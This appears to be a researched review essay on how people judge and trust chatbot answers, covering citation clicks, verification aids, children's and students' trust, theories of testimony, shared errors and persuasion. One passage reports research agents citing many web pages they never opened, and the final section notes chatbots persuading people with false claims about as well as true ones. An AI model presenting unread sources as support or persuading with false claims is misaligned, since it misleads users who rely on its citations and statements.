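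People who checked an answer's citations tended to trust that answer less, but checking may not have lowered their trust. Participants chose which citations to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. Prior doubt would also explain why people who came across a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less. To test whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign half the participants to open the links.

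### What a link says about an answer

Links, like length and detail, are good evidence only if right answers have them more often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models told to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited a source more often than Gemini 3 Pro (in 97.8% of answers versus 84.7%) but was less accurate (85.0% versus 93.7%). Across the six models, citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated, although with so few models only a very strong correlation would have been statistically significant. Within a single model, answers with links may still be more accurate than answers without them.

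Chatbots now rarely invent links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that they hallucinated only 1–2% of their citations. They now more often cite a real page that doesn't support the claim. Li and Aral's participants could have discovered a broken link with one click, but a reader has to open the page and look for the supporting passage to find out that a claim is unsupported.

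A model can cite a real page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tracked AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Across four sets of questions, Sonnet 5 opened 67 of the 3,303 links it cited (2%), and Sol 5.6 opened 25%. An agent may have read an extract in the search results, but an extract can leave out a condition or an exception that changes the meaning.

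### How often people open the sources

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These percentages include people who don't use the service for news. Only about 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly 44% of those users (4 ÷ 9) say they regularly click through. That share is high, but these users are unusually keen on news. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify a story or learn about its source.

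Browsing records show much less clicking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, logged the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary. This slightly understates the true rate because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary.

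*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions in the US led to a visit to another site between October 2024 and July 2025, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In July 2025, 1.3% of single ChatGPT messages led to such a visit. The logs cover every use of ChatGPT, including requests to write an email, where there is nothing to click on, so they don't prove that the survey respondents exaggerated. The survey's 44% doesn't mean that users check 44% of answers either, since someone who says they "often" click through may still open few of the links they see.

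Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy rarely open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, and the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample was tiny, but unlike most users, the students had been told to look for errors.

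AI summaries also reduce clicks on ordinary search results. In the browsing data, people clicked on a result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. An experiment suggests that the summaries cause much of this difference, though the questions that trigger them may also need fewer clicks. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group of them, according to the researchers' article in ProMarket. When summaries appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%.

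Google gives a more favourable figure, saying that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not find a higher rate on most of the sites he checked, though he notes that they weren't a fair sample. Either way, a site's click-through rate doesn't show how many readers checked a claim.

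Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, because without a summary people often have to open a page just to get the answer, and many never look at a second one. Many searches end without a click anyway, up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 according to an estimate cited by UCLA Anderson Review. But a reader who opens a page sees who published it, and may notice a date or caveat that a summary left out.

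### Tools that make checking easier

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge AI answers when they do look at the supporting information. They gave 162 US adults 15 AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one placed a study in Alberta that took place in Scotland. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect using the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an AI-written explanation.

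| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages. If $h$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $m$ the share of wrong ones, then with 30% of answers wrong, the share of all answers accepted ($A$) and the share of correct judgements ($C$) are

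$$A=0.7h+0.3m,\qquad C=0.7h+0.3(1-m)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $m=(A-C+0.3)/0.6$.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made different mistakes. People with the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with the three paragraphs rejected more of the right ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it. This happened mainly with answers that summarised several parts of the article. The type of help did not significantly affect accuracy for simple facts such as a location.

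Irons's participants rejected about 9% of right answers even with the full article open, so people who look things up lose some right answers as well as time. The previous section's case for looking things up left out this loss because it was based on the assumption that a good reference never leads people to reject a right answer.

The best aid depends on how often the AI is wrong. Checking a hundred answers takes people about 34 minutes longer with the full article than with the explanation. When 30 of those answers are wrong, people with the article catch about 10 more errors but also reject 5 more right answers. If only 5 were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would catch fewer than 2 more errors and reject 7 more right answers. The extra time might still be worthwhile for medicine doses, but probably not for trivia.

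The experiment tested AI explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A model that actually checked for errors might have helped more. Irons and colleagues mention earlier evidence that explanations arguing both for and against a claim can reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it.

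They also excluded people who mostly skipped the supporting information, so the results apply to people who use an aid. The click data suggest that most users wouldn't use one. Placing the relevant paragraph next to the answer would at least save readers a click.

### Expressions of doubt

A chatbot can also put its doubts into words. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less and answered more accurately, seemingly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

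Adding the same warning to every answer would be a poor solution. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and the warning makes users discard answers at random, they lose 19 right answers for every wrong one they avoid. They would probably also learn to ignore the warning. Steyvers's results suggest that expressing doubt is more useful when the wording matches the model's real confidence.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

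Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Some designs in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos did this, for example by having people decide on their own before seeing the AI's advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ones that only explained the advice. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

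Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with, but the benefit depends on what they do when the two differ. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a user is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never identical. Out of 100 questions, the user and chatbot would agree on 54, and all 54 answers would be right. The chatbot's 10 errors would all be among the other 46, so the user could find every error by looking up only those. But if the user kept their own answer each time, they would correct 6 errors and replace 36 right answers with wrong ones.

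People tend to stick with their first answer. In Logg's weight-guessing experiment, they moved less than halfway towards advice that was nearly right. Agreement with a chatbot can also mislead people, as when both give the same tempting wrong answer to a puzzle. People who ask a chatbot about a drug they have never heard of have no answer of their own to start from.

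## How do pupils and students weigh chatbots against teachers and textbooks?

Pupils and students mostly say they trust teachers more than machines, but they often ask a machine anyway because doing so is quicker or less embarrassing. Even preschoolers notice when a person or robot makes mistakes. Researchers have rarely asked children to compare a chatbot with a teacher or a textbook on the same question, so much of the evidence comes from studies of robots, voice assistants and Google.

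### Choosing between two informants

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes an experiment psychologists use to study how young children judge sources. A child first watches two people name familiar objects. One always gets the names right and the other always gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. When the two later offer new information, such as the name of an object the child has never seen, preschoolers tend to believe the one who was right before, which is called selective trust. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable informants. Children also favoured informants with attractive social qualities, such as a pleasant manner.

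Researchers have since repeated the experiment with machines. Judith Danovitch and colleagues found that young children relied on a computer that had been accurate before, as Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) note in *Ask Me Anything*. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. Children preferred a new object's name from whichever one had named familiar objects correctly, and leaned towards the robot if both had. They were also more likely to think that a person who made mistakes did things on purpose than a robot that made mistakes.

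In other experiments, young children were more forgiving of people than of machines. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but generally trusted the person even after mistakes. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes an experiment with three- to five-year-olds in which the younger children were more likely to accept new information from a person than from a robot, even when both had been wrong.

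These results conflict on whether children more readily trust a person or a machine, perhaps because the robots and tasks differed. They all show that a machine's past accuracy matters to young children, and it seems to matter more as children get older. In Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann's *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (2026), three-year-olds hesitated to choose an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while five-year-olds chose the robot.

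*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports on a word-guessing game in which a human or robot partner gave several right answers and then several wrong ones. The study compared 168 children aged four to seven with 168 adults. The older children were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults, and they became even more sceptical after the errors.

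A child who knows what a ball is can tell at once that calling it a "shoe" is wrong. Pupils who ask a chatbot about something they haven't learned yet can't spot mistakes this way, so their skill at tracking them is of little use.

### Facts from machines, personal matters from people

As children get older, they also learn to match the source to the question. *Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children aged four to five with children aged seven to eight in two studies of 80 children each. The older children trusted the voice assistant more for facts, and trusted a friend of the experimenter more for personal information about the experimenter. They made the same distinction when they could choose whom to ask.

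Children may be less willing to trust a machine over their own teacher than over a friend of the experimenter. CyberTalk (2019) describes a study in China in which children aged five to eight answered questions such as how many days Mars takes to go round the Sun. They sided with their teacher over a device even when the teacher was wrong. This is reasonable, because few seven-year-olds can check the length of a Martian year and their teacher is usually right. Voice assistants may also have lost some trust by being cautious. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, children found the assistants less trustworthy when they answered "I don't know" to questions about Santa or the tooth fairy.

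By about age ten, children already use some sources that they trust less than others. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (*Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, 2026) asked fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a made-up word.

| Preferred source | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Google and other digital sources | 65% |
| Teachers and others at school | 14% |
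| Family and friends | 12% |
| Books and other printed material | 9% |

Children who chose a person rated the trustworthiness of that person's answers 6.14 out of 7, while those who chose a digital or printed source rated its answers 5.06. Ratings for knowledge were higher for digital and printed sources (5.46) than for people (5.06). Each child rated only the source they had picked, so the figures don't show how the same child would rate both a teacher and Google.

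The children probably preferred digital sources partly because they had to imagine learning the topic within three hours. Most of those who started with a digital or printed source said that if they got stuck, they would switch to a different kind of approach, such as asking a person. Data collection began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A child who gets stuck with a chatbot can ask it another question, which removes one reason for going to a teacher.

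### Children and chatbots

Studies that offer children a chatbot as one of the choices are few and small. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. 98% chose a doctor over a chatbot, but only 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. Health is a personal subject, so children might choose the chatbot more often for homework. The children in this study also chose between kinds of source without seeing any answers.

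Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned a closer test, in which 216 children of the same ages would judge answers to health-related science questions from either a person or a chatbot. They had not begun collecting data when they described the plan.

Some pupils test chatbots with questions they can already answer. Vahedian Movahed and Martin let 63 pupils, aged about 7 or 12 to 14, question a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy or shoes for a few minutes. One seventh-grader, who already knew the answers, asked how big a T. rex was, which dinosaur could fly and how big a pterodactyl was. When the chatbot answered correctly, she decided she could rely on it.

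Three questions are too few to show whether a chatbot is reliable, although checking a source against what you know is a good habit. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time would answer all three correctly about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). The questions a 12-year-old can answer are also likely to be easy for a chatbot, so correct answers to them are even weaker evidence of how it handles questions she can't answer. The pupils in this study generally trusted the chatbot, which ran on a model that is now very old.

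### What pupils mean by "trustworthy"

When pupils call a chatbot trustworthy, they may mean something other than "accurate". In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and set four of its traits on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The traits included confidence, which at the high setting made a chatbot state its answers without hedging, and transparency, which at the high setting made it explain its sources and limits.

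| Builders | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils made their chatbots sound more certain, while high-school students made theirs more open about their limits. In interviews, high-school students often said that a trustworthy chatbot admits what it doesn't know. One suggested uploading a physics textbook for the chatbot to draw on. Younger pupils cared more about whether a chatbot was kind and did its job. According to a teacher, one class discussed whether they could trust a chatbot based on a story character, because the character had eaten a whole picnic.

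Ten of the 34 chatbots that middle-school pupils made for hobbies and fun gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil, who had built one of this kind and a science chatbot, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. A classmate who wanted help with homework couldn't rely on the deliberately wrong answers, so the finding may reflect how pupils judge chatbots they have built more than how they judge ChatGPT.

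The age differences are also uncertain because the two groups had different programs. Middle-school pupils attended a two-day summer camp and many built several chatbots, while the 15 high-school students took a weekly online course and had to build only one. Ozturk and colleagues treat the differences as ideas for later research. Even so, a ten-year-old who calls a chatbot "trustworthy" in a survey may mean that it is kind or obedient.

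In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 152 chatbot users, aged about 16 on average, at three schools in Shanghai. They report relatively high trust, but their survey doesn't clearly support this. The published averages for boys and girls imply an overall score of 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, whose midpoint is 36. The scale also covers matters such as whether chatbots act in the user's interest, so a pupil could score in the middle and still believe most of the chatbots' answers.

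The evidence of high trust comes mainly from interviews with 15 of the pupils. One said that if they were unsure about choosing option B and the chatbot answered D, "I'll definitely believe it". Fourteen had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but few had stopped using the chatbot. Many blamed their own wording and tried again. They are sometimes right, since the Oxford medical trial showed that small changes in wording can change an answer. But pupils who blame themselves for every bad answer won't learn how often the chatbot is wrong. Most also said they understood AI well but couldn't explain how it works when asked.

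### University students and their teachers

Researchers have asked university students more directly about teachers. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but relied on AI more. The students also liked that nobody could judge the questions they asked it.

A much larger survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities, Henderson, Bearman and colleagues' *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (2025), found a similar split. Students trusted teachers' feedback more but valued AI feedback for its convenience, according to FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*. They liked that AI feedback was quick and easy to understand, and they saw it as less risky than asking a teacher. Lack of contact with teachers is unlikely to be the main reason they valued AI, since 92% of the students attended activities on campus, according to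 Open Forum's *How students use*.

Students have reason to trust a teacher's feedback on an essay more than a chatbot's, even if the chatbot knows the subject just as well, because the teacher who will mark the essay knows best what will earn marks. The survey, conducted between August and October 2024, doesn't show whether students would also trust a teacher more about a historical date or a chemical formula.

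Trust in chatbots also varies with what students use them for. Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025). Students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, where they can check the output by running the code or reading the original text. They trusted it least for entertainment and for providing references. Those who used it more than once a week gave it an average of 3.43 out of 5 for overall trust, and the rest gave it 2.85.

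Students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than other students did (3.06 against 3.35). The difference was barely statistically significant, and the Shanghai survey found no significant link between AI literacy and trust. Both studies relied on students' ratings of their own knowledge, and the Shanghai interviews suggest that students can overrate what they know.

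Trust in ChatGPT's references was the best single predictor of overall trust in it. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, because ChatGPT was known to get references wrong. A simpler explanation is that anyone who trusts ChatGPT even for what it does worst probably trusts it for everything else. One student interviewed for the study had trusted ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found they didn't exist.

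### What each source offers

Someone has usually chosen and ordered a textbook's material, and others have checked it before publication. The text is also fixed, so many people read the same page. Suppose one reader in 500 would notice a particular mistake. If 10,000 pupils use the book, about 20 will notice it, and one complaint could lead to a correction in the next edition. A chatbot writes a new answer for each pupil, who may be its only reader, so the chance that anyone notices a similar mistake may be just one in 500. However, a printed mistake stays in the classroom until the school replaces the book.

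A teacher can't review every sentence before saying it, but knows the class and can see when a pupil is lost. A chatbot mostly has to go by what the pupil types, and a confused pupil may not know what to type. Teachers also have to face the same pupils again after a mistake. In the Australian survey, students worried that AI lacked knowledge of their subject and context. UTS's *GenAI vs teachers* (2025) adds that AI can produce long descriptions and summaries, while teachers are better at picking out what needs to improve.

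Students can ask a chatbot question after question at any hour. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape*, interviewed 20 US students who had just used ChatGPT and Google to learn how the internet and the power grid work. One complained that Google had led them to three websites with different explanations when they wanted one simple explanation. Another liked asking ChatGPT to explain something as if to an eighth-grader. A third called ChatGPT "practically a teacher on my computer".

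These are good reasons to use a chatbot, especially for a pupil who would otherwise not ask. But the students all rated themselves fairly skilled with AI, so others may find it less helpful.

None of these studies compares pupils' confidence in the same right and wrong answers when the answers are labelled as coming from a teacher, a textbook, Wikipedia or a chatbot. Without such a test, we can't say whether pupils trust chatbots too much compared with their textbooks, or whether they spot a chatbot's mistakes less often than a teacher's. There is some reason to expect pupils to misjudge written sources. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024) argues that children are good at judging the knowledge of people around them, but can't use that skill on text separated from the person who wrote it.

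## What changes when no person visibly stands behind an answer?

Adults, like children, judge what they hear partly by who says it. They can't apply most of the checks they would run on a speaker to a chatbot, though they can still compare its answer with what they already know. Few people ever inspected their doctor's training or a textbook's references themselves, but they benefit from inspections that other people carry out, and nobody has inspected a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

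### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people routinely check whether others might be misinforming them. It compares this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a crowded street, who trust one another not to collide, but only because they all watch where the others are going.

Some of the checks concern the speaker, who has to be competent (have the right information) and benevolent (want to share it). Both can change with the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Other checks concern the message. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either what Lucy said or your belief that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues think people notice such clashes with little extra effort, because understanding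 a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind.

This second kind of check is limited by the reader's knowledge. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, imagines a student asking an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the answer is that each bounce "uses up" energy, a student who knows that energy can't vanish will see the mistake. Another wrong answer mentions the work-energy theorem and attributes the loss to gravity draining energy as the ball rises. Gravity gives all of that energy back on the way down, but the student may not think of this, and the answer sounds like physics. With a human tutor, the student could instead consider whether the tutor knows the subject.

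### The checks that stop working

People can discount a friend's praise for a supplement if the friend sells it. The company behind a chatbot, or anyone who pays that company, could also influence an answer, but readers can rarely tell from the answer whether they did. People look for such influence anyway. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students at a London university used Microsoft's Copilot to find the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient. The students often suspected that websites could pay to be cited, as they can pay to appear in search results, but weren't sure whether this happened.

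A person's confidence is normally informative because people who are confidently wrong lose credibility. The psychologist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, has argued partly for this reason that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch replies that the argument doesn't apply to LLMs, since training makes them sound trustworthy without giving them a reputation to lose. That is a little too strong, because companies do lose customers over bad answers. But those losses affect the whole product, perhaps months later, and a single wrong claim brings hardly any penalty. In Seymour's study, trust in Copilot didn't seem to depend on people's earlier dealings with Microsoft, although the partisan reactions to Grok suggest that the company matters to some users.

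People can also ask a speaker where they heard something. An LLM mostly can't trace a claim it learned in training back to its origin. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of what people say better than who said something or what would count against it. Links restore some of this information, but only for readers who open them. One of Seymour's participants asked about the drawbacks of thyme and assumed that a cited page was reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe a way of talking to people in distress, with the herb's name as a memory aid. The participant had judged the answer correct because it seemed logical, but now began to wonder about it.

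Kubsch suggests that readers imagine a speaker when none is visible. Someone who thinks of science as technical and settled may imagine an expert behind a chatbot's formal prose, while someone from a community that science has harmed may imagine a person they distrust. Neither reader has learned anything about the answer's accuracy. This prediction still needs testing, but it would help explain why tone matters so much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly warns that chatbots' cooperative manner may make people less vigilant.

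### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Philosophers disagree about why "testimony", their term for what people learn by being told, justifies belief. On one view, a statement is evidence like any other, and is good evidence if the source is usually right. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that this view leaves out the speaker. A person who tells you something also assures you that it is true, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it.

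The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difference with an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you, you may conclude that I am about to travel, but I haven't promised you anything. If I tell you "I am leaving town", I take responsibility for that being true. If Moran is right, a chatbot's answer is more like packing the suitcase, unless somebody takes responsibility for the answer.

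*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) reviews who might be responsible for a chatbot's answer. Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. For machines, Nickel thinks responsibility lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". The comparison works best when an organisation adopts the output as its own, such as a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. It works less well for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company decided what to tell a particular user.

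Butlin and Viebahn argue that current chatbots can't make assertions, because nobody can penalise them for false answers. Users can keep track of a chatbot's errors, and developers can retrain it, but losing credibility isn't bad for the chatbot itself. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. The button makes the thermometer more accurate, but we wouldn't say that its readings have become assertions.

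Williams and Bayne place chatbots' output between a thermometer's reading and a person's assertion, because chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their statements much as people do. They call this output "proto-assertion" and liken it to a toddler answering "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) goes further and argues that people already treat chatbots' output as testimony, since they give it more or less credit depending on the subject and the chatbot's track record. But people adjust their trust in weather apps in the same way, so this habit doesn't settle whether they treat chatbots' output as testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, objects that the usual theories assume a human speaker. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces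 without direct human involvement and that seem to the user like a person's.

A thermometer gives no assurances, yet people are right to believe one that they know works well. A chatbot's answer can justify belief in the same way, but only if users know how reliable it is on that kind of question, and few do. A patient can leave more of the work of judging reliability to a doctor, who has to answer for the advice. However, *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) points out that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't provide grounds for it.

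### One question, five sources

Someone who has been feeling low might ask whether St John's wort, a herbal supplement, is safe. The answer depends on what else they take. Many people use the supplement without harm, but it can make the contraceptive pill less effective and interact dangerously with some antidepressants.

| Source | Who chose the content | Who can be held to account | What the reader can inspect |
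|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The doctor, guided by training and official advice | The doctor, who can lose their licence | Qualifications, and reasons if the patient asks |
| Textbook | Named authors and editors | The authors and publisher | References, edition and date |
| Wikipedia article | Volunteer editors, many using pseudonyms | Rarely any one person, though editors can undo changes and block accounts | Sources, past versions and editors' discussions |
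| Social media post | The person who posted it | That person, if anyone can identify them | Profile, earlier posts and replies |
| Chatbot | Nobody chose the exact words, but the company shaped them through training and instructions | The company, if anyone | Any links, and further answers to questions |

Wikipedia shows that a source can work without a visible author. Most readers don't know who wrote an article, but they can look up when an editor removed a warning about a supplement and what reason the editor gave. A social media post usually has a visible author, who may well be selling the supplement, and readers who can see that know to be careful.

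A doctor's authority rests on checks that the patient never sees. Sperber and colleagues note that doctors count as experts because they have proved their knowledge to people better qualified to judge it. Companies test their models on medical questions, which is the nearest thing a chatbot has to a licensing exam. But the results predict a model's next answer less reliably than an exam predicts a doctor's, because a model's abilities are more uneven.

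Only the doctor and the chatbot can ask what else the person is taking. If the chatbot doesn't ask and the person doesn't think to mention the pill, there may be nobody else to catch the omission. Kubsch contrasts this with science, where reviewers and colleagues look for the mistakes that one researcher misses. He cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues in which doctors judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. That rate is worrying, but we can't tell from it whether a social media search or a rushed appointment would have been safer.

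### Do combined answers hide the range of sources?

The best-known argument that people lose something when a single answer replaces separate sources comes from *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), which argues that people often search to learn what kinds of source exist, and that a single blended answer prevents this. Shah (2024) recalls in *Are We Ok With “Overviews” For Our Information Needs?* that he and the linguist Emily Bender developed the argument in 2021, before ChatGPT, in response to Google's work on LaMDA, a conversational model.

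One of their examples is a tenant who asks who can help them avoid eviction. The relevant websites belong to governments, charities, religious groups and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of results gives the tenant a chance to notice these differences, whereas an answer could draw on any mixture of the sites without showing it. Similarly, an American looking for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not realise that the right number depends on their insurer or hospital. Seeing several results with different organisations' names might alert them to this, but a single phone number wouldn't.

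Shah and Bender also worry that such an answer comes in a "disembodied voice," which seems objective because it isn't a person's and seems to have access to everything anyone knows.

Parts of their argument are now out of date. They thought it would take "science-fiction level advances" for a chatbot to replace the human specialist who asks the caller about their insurance, but current chatbots can ask such questions. The claim about hidden range has held up better. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries on Google and on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with web search. The model cited a median of three sources, while Google's first page listed nine or ten results. By the paper's measure of overlap, the two shared only about 40 of their 100 most-used sites. Social media accounted for 13.4% of Google's results and 0.1% of the model's citations.

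A narrower range isn't always worse. The tenant is better off if the system leaves out the predatory companies, and a person asking about St John's wort may lose little if it omits Facebook. But the system makes the selection, and the reader can't see what it left out.

Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" also became rarer, falling from 2.5% of the model's words when it answered from memory to 1.5% when it searched the web. In Google's AI Overviews the figure was 1.0%. Words expressing certainty declined too, but by less. Some of the drop in tentative words may be justified, since a model that has just looked something up has less reason to be unsure.

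### What human sources hide, and what a chatbot can show

Shah and Bender concede that ordinary search engines also repeat prejudices and put misinformation next to reliable pages, and that a chatbot can suit simple look-ups. People are imperfect sources too. A doctor may know little about herbs, and a textbook may leave out a theory its authors dislike. Some of the vigilance that chatbots make impossible never worked very well. Sperber and colleagues point out that even trained people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour, and that many reputations spread among people who can't judge whether they are deserved.

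Chatbots also allow some checks that other sources don't. A user can ask for reasons, sources and the best case against the answer. Few doctors have time to explain the case against their own advice, and readers can't question a textbook.

Asking a chatbot for the opposing case helps users find considerations that the first answer left out. It is a poor way to find out which side is right, because a capable chatbot can write a convincing case for either. Kubsch makes the related point that asking the same chatbot, or a second one, to check the first answer produces another answer, which the user must again decide whether to accept.

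Chatbots can also misjudge the sources they combine. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models sets of conflicting sources, some of which contained invented statistics, such as an impossibly narrow margin of error. The models gave these statistics as much weight as valid ones. Yet one model, Claude Opus 4.5, detected all the invented statistics when it was given them in isolation. Someone using a chatbot to judge the evidence on St John's wort may therefore do better to ask about each study separately than to ask for an overall verdict.

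### When many people ask the same few models

Agreement between people is good evidence only if they reached their views independently, as Sperber and colleagues note. Suppose a supplement is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and three friends, each right 90% of the time, all say it is safe. If they worked it out separately, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.1^3}\approx 99.9\%$$

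If all three repeated what the same chatbot told them, and the chatbot is also right 90% of the time, the chance that their answer is right is still only 90%. Someone who hears them agree may not know that they share one source.

Using different chatbots helps, but they aren't fully independent. The six models that accepted invented statistics came from four model families. Chatbots and search engines can also rely on the same page. In Huang and colleagues' study, Wikipedia appeared in Google's results for 81% of queries and in GPT-4o-mini's citations for 49%, so both must have pointed to it for at least 30%. The overlap is probably lower in everyday use, because the queries came from a collection that Google built from searches with a Wikipedia page near the top of the results.

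Many of Seymour and colleagues' participants said they would check Copilot's answers with a search engine, even though they believed Copilot had used one to find them. Such a check can show that the AI misread a page but may not reveal that the page itself is wrong.

Shared sources also change how errors spread. If 1,000 people each ask a different doctor the same question, and each doctor has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get a wrong answer. Any of them who seeks a second opinion will probably hear a different answer. Now suppose all 1,000 ask one chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on one question in ten. It still misleads an average of 100 people per question, but it misleads nobody on nine of the questions and everyone on the tenth. Checking with someone else who asked the chatbot then only confirms the mistake. But if somebody finds the mistake,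 the company can fix it for everyone at once.

Real chatbots fall between these cases because their answers vary with the user's wording. Some users get a better answer as a result, but the variation can also make a shared error harder to recognize, since each person sees it in different words.

When an AI summary gets the news wrong, people blame the news provider as well as the AI developer, according to BBC research released alongside the audit of AI news answers. Readers who see only the summary can't tell where an error arose, so some doubt about the provider is reasonable. But if a newspaper gets 2% of its facts wrong and a chatbot misreports another 10%, the chatbot introduced about five in six of the errors in the summary. Readers could see who was at fault by opening the article, but few do. The newspaper can then lose trust over a sentence it never published, and it can't send a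 correction to the people who read the summary.

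## Are chatbots more persuasive than other sources?

In text conversations about politics, leading chatbots have changed opinions more than debate champions and professional canvassers did, mainly by making more claims than a person has time to type. Chatbots are more persuasive when people see them as neutral, but most of the effect remains when people don't. False claims also seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, so a change of mind after talking to a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

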